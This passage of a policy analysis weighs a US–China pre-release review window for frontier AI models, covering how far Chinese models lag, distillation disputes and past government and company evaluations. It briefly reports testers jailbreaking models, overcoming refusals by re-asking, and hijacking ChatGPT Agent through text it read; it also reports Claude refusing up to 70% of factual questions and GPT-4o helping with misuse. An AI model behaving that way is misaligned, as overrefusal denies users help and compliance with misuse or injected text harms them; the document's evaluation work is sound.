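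| Route | Who reads the report | Who gains most | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to government | Officials in both countries, with their specialists | Governments, which control what leaves | Developers, whose reports could become bargaining chips |
| Each developer to its own government | Home government only | Developers, which disclose the least | People in the other country, who get little or no warning |
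| Paired technical institutes | Specialists in both countries | The public, if the comments are good | Institute staff, and developers whose reports could reach security services |
| Neutral third party | An outside institute first, then specialists in both countries | Both governments, which get an independent check on redactions | Everyone, if somebody breaks into the institute |

The best arrangement would probably start with developers reporting to their own governments, then add paired institutes once reporting worked in both countries. Each government would check the redacted copy before it went to the other country, and the institutes would then deal with each other directly for the rest of the window. For an American model, CAISI would handle the main report, the Energy Department's laboratories would receive the weapons sections, and Treasury's clearinghouse would receive the unpatched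 flaws. CAISI would also read the redacted reports from China. The NSA and the Chinese security services could advise on their own country's models, but the agreement should forbid them to use the other country's reports for attacks.

A neutral institute could be added later, only to settle disputes over redactions. It would need to see only the disputed passages, so it would be a much less attractive target. Before any of this could start, Washington would have to give CAISI a permanent director and a larger budget, and Beijing would have to choose a laboratory and order Chinese developers to cooperate with it.

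## Should Chinese developers be included?

Both governments have reason to ask whether the arrangement needs Chinese developers. Beijing would be telling its developers to delay products while they try to catch up, and Washington would be relying on Beijing to enforce the delay. The answer depends on which part China would join. Chinese developers could write risk reports and wait before each release, and Chinese institutions could read the reports on American models. The main arguments for including China are about having its developers wait, while most American fears are about letting Chinese institutions read the reports.

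### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are months behind American ones, and estimates of the gap vary with what they compare. If the gap were years, a review window for American developers alone would cover nearly every dangerous new model.

The best evidence on a dangerous ability comes from a British study from July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that usually take someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

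AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier when it was released. The headline gap of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, and the next best can be further behind. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks.

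In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI thinks its method slightly underrates open models because it didn't tune the set-up for them. But it warns that the results don't show whether open models will repeat the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The study covers only hacking, so the gap for Chinese models could be smaller or larger in biology.

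Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Epoch also finds a shorter gap of about four months between open and closed models, but this is not a comparison of Chinese and American ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but says the true gap is probably about two months longer because Epoch counts from public release. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

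| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open models with closed ones, on hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI's trends report | Open models with closed ones, on outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch, open models | Open models with the frontier | About 4 months |
| Epoch, Chinese models | Chinese models with American ones, by public release | About 7 months on average |
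| ChinaTalk | Chinese models with American ones, drawing on Epoch and others | 6 to 7 months |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | His own judgement of the American lead | 6 to 9 months |

Sacks's estimate comes from Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), which also reported that GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 at best matched the older Opus 4.6. People who try a new model for a weekend may well underestimate the gap that careful tests show, though they can also overestimate it.

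Money and chips explain much of the lag. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Kyle Chan said that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's planned annual spending.

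### Weights that nobody can recall

A two-week wait would do more good before a typical Chinese release than before a typical American one, because Chinese developers publish so many of their best models as open weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls these models "unavoidable" in the global market. AISI got past the Chinese models' safeguards without any retraining. V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again.

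The most dangerous releases may come soon. In June, Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If a Chinese developer published the weights of such a model on the day it finished training, the release would undo much of the benefit of Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview, and no American review window would apply.

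The lag would make Chinese models easier to review. Testers would usually have had several months with American models of similar ability, so their tests would be ready. A Chinese report would cover when the weights will become public, how quickly someone could strip out the safeguards, and how much time defenders have left to repair their software. It would probably not reveal a new kind of danger.

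Two weeks would be long enough for the typical repair but not for the slow ones. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research on flaws that attackers were already using before anyone else knew about them. The median time from detecting such an attack to patching the flaw is nine days, and the mean is 34.

Mosk's working paper measures what defenders gain from getting a model early. Compared with Chinese technology firms, the American companies in Project Glasswing more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in their software. Attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures, since the share of these flaws they exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4% before the launch. Anthropic chose the companies, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, and nobody can count the flaws that remain undiscovered. Still, the results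 are encouraging for anyone who wants to warn defenders before a release.

Chinese companies such as Huawei and Lenovo got none of this help, although people in many countries use their products. A risk report wouldn't provide the same help, because the Glasswing companies benefited from running the model on their own code. A reader of the report in Beijing would only learn that such a model was coming.

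### Would an American wait help China catch up?

Some Americans fear that any delay at home would give Chinese developers time to catch up. ChinaTalk argues that longer release delays would hurt the United States much less than people expect, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

ChinaTalk says Chinese developers benefit from "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data cheaply a few months after American labs paid full price for it, and copy methods that others have already proved. The newsletter uses a calculation by the Institute for Progress to estimate how much this helps. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation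 reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

Suppose distillation and similar methods put Chinese developers six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American developers start releasing each new model six months later. Chinese developers would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' released models may hardly change. American companies would continue their research during the delay. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

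The same reasoning applies to a two-week delay, but the effect is tiny. If American releases are delayed by *d* days, and a fraction *f* of that delay also slows Chinese developers because the models they copy arrive later, the gap between released models shrinks by (1 − *f*) × *d*. The gap between the best American models in-house and the best Chinese ones grows by *f* × *d*, provided that the Americans keep working at full speed. If Chinese developers don't need new American models at all, *f* is zero and they gain the full 14 days on released models, or about 7% of a seven-month gap. They gain seven days if *f* is a half and nothing if *f* is one.

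Nobody has measured *f* for such a short delay. It is probably above zero. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese labs it caught were copying its generally available models, and a model under review wouldn't be available. But *f* is probably well below one, because a Chinese developer that is collecting millions of answers from an American model can keep using the old model for another fortnight. Published research, second-hand training data and theft don't depend on the release date either.

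Better defences against copying would weaken ChinaTalk's argument further, since a developer that can't copy new models loses nothing when their release is delayed. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate in recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that these gains will last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and anyone who uses a model for programming can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs.

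China's gain from an American-only window also doesn't build up from one release to the next. If American developers hold every model for two weeks but keep training on schedule, each model arrives two weeks late, so Chinese developers catch up by at most two weeks in total. Lower prices already give customers a better reason to switch to Chinese models than a short wait would. On hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI found that each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices.

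So the window is short enough for the United States to go first. But ChinaTalk's argument does not address the risk from Chinese open-weight models, because even if an American delay slowed Chinese developers by a full two weeks, they would still release their next models without a review.

### The quarrel over copying

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models since at least late 2024, which makes it harder to imagine these companies and governments exchanging reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies spread their requests over many routes and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that copying is "the core—not merely a supplement"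 of the companies' strategy.

American developers had made similar accusations before. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges, that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

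China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry defended distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It said American companies extensively distil Chinese models too, and accused Washington of double standards and of using security agencies to protect a monopoly. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but also said China was ready for constructive talks on AI between equals.

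The Chinese ministry defends distillation in general, and Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the American agencies also accept it as a legitimate research technique. The agencies object to its scale, to the false accounts and to the copying of features that the developers had restricted. The ministry's defence doesn't address the false accounts. But many of the numbers come from American companies that compete with the firms they accuse, and the agencies don't say in their advisory that Beijing ordered the copying.

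The dispute over copying American models is a poor reason to exempt Chinese developers from a review window. If a company has copied an American model's abilities without its safeguards, reviewers should see the resulting model before anyone publishes its weights.

The risk of copying is a better reason to limit what Chinese reviewers can do with American models than to exclude Chinese developers, but even with reviewers the risk is small. A reviewer in Beijing who sent 10,000 prompts during four days of supervised queries would collect 0.06% as many exchanges as Anthropic reported in February, and the model would go on sale a week later anyway. A more serious concern is what China's security services could learn from the review's report.

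Besides theft, Amodei fears Chinese leadership in AI, which he warned in his September essay would put America and everyone else in "grave danger", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues for protecting the American advantage, mostly by not making it easier for China to catch up. Someone who shares this view should object to detailed reports reaching Beijing, but has little reason to object to Chinese developers waiting two weeks, since that would slow them down. If China did take the lead, Americans would want reports on Chinese models even more.

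### What Chinese developers publish about safety

A more practical objection is that Chinese developers make few safety results public. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, searched for safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to the Indian Express, the firm found model-specific results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results that were public at or before launch. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

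SemiAnalysis counted only published figures or substantive findings on topics such as harmful answers, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. It didn't count a company's statement that it had trained its model to be safe. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 adds that the researchers didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. They also warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because each company names and counts its versions differently.

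For the purposes of a review, these rules make the 3.6% figure look worse than it is. The total includes 116 research models and many small variants that no shared review would cover, and it goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. The study has no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, but counting every American release by the same rules might also produce a low percentage.

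Companies may also have tested their models without publishing the results. DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to look for weaknesses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in 2025. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable risk", according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so a buyer can't tell which company's model did badly.

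SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control, the main subjects of a risk report. This is more worrying than the percentages. A Chinese developer's first few reports might be thin, either because it hadn't run the tests or because it had never had to explain them to outsiders. Of the 31 published results, 22 appeared only after launch, when a reviewer's comments would have come too late.

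Some developers outside China also do poor safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its best grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the French company Mistral came last and the American company xAI fell to seventh. The institute calls inadequate safety a global problem. Poor safety work would be a weak reason to exclude a developer from a safety review.

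Chinese developers have promised more than they have published. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to define the risks it would not accept and to hold back any model it couldn't keep within those limits. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate commitments on safety teams, adversarial testing and transparency through a Chinese industry alliance. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and judging by the SemiAnalysis figures, the transparency commitment appears to have changed little so far.

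China's research institutes have done more. Besides its risk framework, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the assessment's concerns and findings were much like those of Western labs. Concordia AI runs a platform that independently evaluates frontier models. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. *AI Safety in China #23* reported in late 2025 that Chinese researchers had also published papers on the risk that AI agents copy themselves and on ways to stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. The work on retraining is especially useful for models with open weights.

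A compulsory review might suit Chinese developers better than a voluntary one. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, says that the country's frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Labs with that attitude will probably submit a decent report if the regulator requires one, but very little otherwise.

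### Beijing's objections

Chinese officials have objected to the proposals that accompanied a short wait before release, but they have not publicly rejected the wait itself. In his September essay, Amodei called for both a global slowdown and continued limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Asked about the essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

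The objection has some force, because a country that can't buy the best chips has reason to be suspicious when the country blocking the sale asks everyone to slow down. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Several people who spoke to the Asia Society at the Shanghai conference argued that the American restrictions can undermine safety.

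That may be true of safety research, which can use a lot of computing power, but it is a weak excuse for skipping a review. At the developers' advertised prices, ten runs of AISI's simulated network attack would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A company short of chips can still run tests this cheap, though a shortage of people who know how to design and interpret them might prevent it from doing so.

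Other Chinese officials and experts are more supportive of safety measures. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. In late 2025, an expert at a leading Chinese national security think tank warned that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could lead great powers to misjudge each other. When the US–China dialogue began in May 2026, Concordia AI described the mood among Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic.

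The developers themselves say much less. Most of the companies in the September advisory didn't immediately answer the Associated Press, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. At the Shanghai conference, the goodwill gesture people requested most was removing Chinese organisations from American blacklists. Beijing could naturally ask for that in return for joining a review, but MacCarthy and Schonander would refuse to trade it.

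### Four ways to include them, or not

The governments have four main options. They differ in which developers wait and in whose reports cross the border.

| Option | American developers wait? | Chinese developers wait? | Do reports cross the border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developers only | Yes | No | No |
| Separate national windows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese developers above a threshold | Yes | Only with dangerous models | Yes, once a Chinese model qualifies |
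| Full mutual exchange | Yes | Yes, with every frontier model | Yes |

A window for American developers alone could start soonest, because it wouldn't require Beijing's cooperation. It would cover most new dangers when they first appear, since American models usually reach them months before Chinese ones. It would be enough if the lag grew to a year or more, as ChinaTalk's estimate implies it might if drafting stopped. It would also be more defensible if Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models. But AISI's evidence currently suggests that the gap is shrinking and that the leading open models come from China.

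With separate national review windows, each developer would report to its own government and wait. Neither country would have to reveal anything to the other, which addresses the worry about theft and respects Beijing's demand for equal treatment. But Americans would have to take China's reviews on trust. This option would look much better if China's internet regulator applied its filing rules to open weights and visibly delayed an important company's release. It would look worse if well-known Chinese models kept appearing without published results or any sign of a wait.

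A threshold would include Chinese developers only when their models became dangerous enough, which would save a great deal of work. The 857 releases in the SemiAnalysis study come to about 150 a year from nine companies. If each one required a report, there would be nearly five times as many as the 32 that would already keep two review teams busy at each receiving body.

The threshold should be a fixed level of ability, at least for open weights. A rule that covers only models within ten per cent of the best one could fail when it was most needed. Mosk gives scores from ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. The rule would have covered only models that scored at least about 51.5, so it would have exempted GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and every Chinese model of the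 time. Each time an American company made a big advance, more Chinese models would become exempt without having become any safer.

If the threshold were instead Mythos Preview's score, a Chinese model would qualify when it became that good at hacking, even if American models were better by then. The best evidence for this option would be independent tests showing that a Chinese open-weight model had reached that level. AISI already runs suitable tests and had planned to include Moonshot's Kimi K3. Beijing might complain that Americans had set the threshold, so it would help if Chinese institutes chose some of the tests.

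Full mutual exchange would offer the most protection if it worked, because specialists in each country could question every frontier developer. It would also give each government the most information about its rival. Evidence that both countries had enforced their own windows for about a year would support it, as would evidence that foreign reviewers noticed things the home reviewers had missed. The governments could test whether foreign reviewers do so by exchanging redacted reports on models that had already been on sale for six months. Little in those reports would still be sensitive, and if the reviewers' comments were useless, the governments would have no reason to send anything newer.

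On present evidence, the United States should start its own review window without waiting for China, and press China to run a matching one, starting with open-weight models. The two countries should exchange reports only when a Chinese model reaches the fixed threshold. The exchange would then give American officials two weeks' warning before the weights of a Mythos-level model became public.

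## What cross-border reviews of AI models have already taken place?

Specialists working for the British government have been testing unreleased American models since 2024, but an exchange of reports between Washington and Beijing would be new. The British tests are a guide to what outside reviewers can find before a launch. Because Britain is an American ally, they are a much weaker guide to whether a rival would give reviewers access.

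### The American and British tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the institute's posts. The American institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, said it would work closely with the British institute when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. By December the institutes had tested a new model from each company.

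The first model that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) tested together was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and results throughout. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff read the results of a practice set of tasks to find faults in the set-up, then corrected the prompts and test environments before running the full set. They still found a few bugs at the end. The institutes gave Anthropic their first findings before the release.

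The model was about as capable as others already on sale. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 13 of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model. In the British tests, it solved 36% of the "apprentice" level challenges, compared with 29% for the best of the others. It did much worse than human experts on most sets of biology questions, though it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it software for analysing DNA. The British institute didn't publish its own biology results.

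The American testers got around the model's safeguards in most cases with public jailbreaks, and the British testers routinely did so with a mixture of public and private ones. Anthropic could have acted on this finding before the launch, but neither institute's summary mentions any change to the model. The institutes warned readers not to treat their results as a judgment of whether the model was safe to release.

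The second test, of OpenAI's o1, shows how two competent reviewers can disagree. In the American hacking tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 challenges, four more than the best comparison model. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, these included three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. In the British tests, o1 solved only 36% of the apprentice-level challenges, while the best comparison model solved 46%. About two thirds of the British challenges were private, so the two institutes were mostly using different challenges. The version they tested also had trouble using tools, and both institutes had to write workarounds.

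An American official who saw only the American results would have thought o1 was the best of the tested models at hacking, while a British official could have thought it was worse than an earlier model. Specialists from allied countries can resolve this in a phone call. If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory disagreed in the same way about a Chinese model, each government might suspect the other of distorting the results. Comments in a shared review should therefore name the tests and give the raw counts.

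The NSA and CISA advised the American institute on hacking, and two other parts of the government advised it on biology. American security agencies have therefore already advised on a joint review of an unreleased model. Beijing is unlikely to be as comfortable with their involvement as London was.

The institutes said only that they had each model for "a limited period", which makes these tests less useful for deciding how long a review window should be. The developers had the findings in time to use them, but the institutes didn't publish them until 28 days after the release of the upgraded Sonnet and 13 days after the release of o1.

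### Reviews of American models since then

The two institutes seem to have stopped publishing joint reports on new American models. AISI's list, which runs to late October 2026, includes only one other joint report on a named model, the Chinese model Kimi K3. But Britain kept testing American models by itself. In November 2025 it published results from a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and in 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch. The two institutes may still share findings in private.

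They also continued to work with the same companies. The best evidence that a foreign reviewer can change a product comes from AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The British testers had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned them for this kind of testing.

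The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by fixing parts of the product, changing how it enforced its rules and retraining some of its filters. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were much stronger. A general way around all of them still existed, but finding it took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

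CAISI did related work on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two new flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. But when it combined them with a technique that hijacks the agent through text the agent reads, about half of its attempts succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day.

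This is OpenAI's own account, and a company is unlikely to publish an account of a collaboration that went badly. But UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST also says both companies improved their security as a result of work CAISI did with UK AISI.

The repairs suggest that two weeks is enough to fix some problems but not others. A company can fix a specific vulnerability in a day, but strengthening OpenAI's biological safeguards took about three months of attack and repair. The 14-day timetable allows for one round. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release. A Chinese reviewer is very unlikely to get three months to test an American company's safeguards, so a shared review would have to rely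 on the developer's own government for the longer testing.

Even the best of these reviews depended on what the companies were willing to show. Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

### What the international network learned about testing

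Ten governments have tried a more modest form of cooperation through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 and is coordinated by Britain. They test models together, mainly to find out whether their methods agree. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

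In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes spent part of October and November 2024 testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that was already public. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to learn about the testing itself. On a set of school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American test. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the three teams had to share their code and the model's answers to find out why the scores differed. Their programs read the answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of space to reason. After corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

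The scores differed more on a reading test. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, which gave it more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. It scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the British one, both of which used simpler instructions.

This is a problem for a rule that requires a review of any model within ten per cent of the best score. Llama's British score was 11% below its American score, so if the American score had been the best, the British score would have been too low to require a review. The American and Chinese institutes would have to agree on prompts, limits and scoring before they could use a common threshold. This is another reason to begin with the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected.

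The third exercise, in July 2025, was harder because it tested agents. The network tried two models on about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the highest safety pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with around 99% in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different. The network withheld the models' names and did not describe any changes by their developers.

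The exercise also showed that automatic grading is unreliable. When the testers used other models as judges, the grades differed from those of human graders in 23% to 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. In separate hacking tests, the test computers had faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. A reviewer with four days for testing might be tempted to trust the automatic scores and could miss both problems.

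One of the nine languages was Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part, because China isn't a member of the network. MacCarthy and Schonander call its exclusion unfortunate. The United States wasn't among the listed participants in the third exercise, but it is still a member. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes it among the ten members, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of practices that members had agreed on.

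That July 2026 post introduced the network's first guidance document, which covers choosing tests, keeping results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. The guidance is public, so American and Chinese officials could use it as a starting point without China joining the network. Essays from two members would also help. Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous biological or hacking material and details of jailbreaks. France's institute suggests first deciding which results would change the next step, then running light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile, as reviewers with two weeks would have to do anyway.

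### Competitors testing each other

Companies have reviewed their rivals' models too. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All the models were already on sale, and each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test more freely.

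OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in the other's models. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, including requests related to drugs and biological weapons, while o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released by then, was better at resisting misuse. It may well have been, but the improvement is hard to credit to the exchange because OpenAI would have been working on those problems anyway.

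The exchange also continued despite a commercial dispute. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. This is an encouraging example for American and Chinese developers, whose dispute over copying is much worse. Access for safety testing can continue when relations go bad if it has its own rules.

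American AI developers were cooperating more by September 2026, though few details are available. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared this to airlines and aircraft makers, which compete but have long worked together on safety. The report doesn't mention any company testing another's unreleased model. A bill in Congress would make it easier for companies to share information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, which suggests that its sponsors see Chinese developers as a source of these threats rather than as partners.

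### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the only well-documented cases of the US or Chinese government reviewing the other country's AI models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The weights were public, so it didn't need the company's permission. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue against relying on foreign AI. For both reasons, DeepSeek might not treat the published findings as friendly advice.

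Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. Again, the developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had already released the model, on 6 November. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though it was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 came much closer to a review before release. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, a week after the launch but four days before the deadline for publishing the weights.

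NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind the best American models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. In none of the 41 tasks did K3 achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

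K3 looks more dangerous in the second test, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts, according to AISI figures that Mosk cites. It was the first model to complete the attack. If the conditions were similar, a Chinese model completed it about three months later. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so K3 wouldn't necessarily succeed against a real company.

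The assessment covered only some of K3's hacking abilities. NIST says the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests it could run, and K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. With Moonshot's help, the institutes might have been able to run more tests.

The assessment found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attacks or break into the network. It would have been natural to send this finding to the developer, Moonshot, but NIST doesn't describe any contact with the company. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. There is no sign that the assessment affected that decision.

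Chinese institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have tested Western models as well, but they have less access than American testers do. Americans can download most leading Chinese models, while most leading American models are available only through their developers' services. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, and since September 2025 it has also barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate, as Mosk notes. China would therefore learn much less than the United States from a review that relied on public access.

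### Reports to Brussels

The European Union already asks developers for something close to a risk report. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

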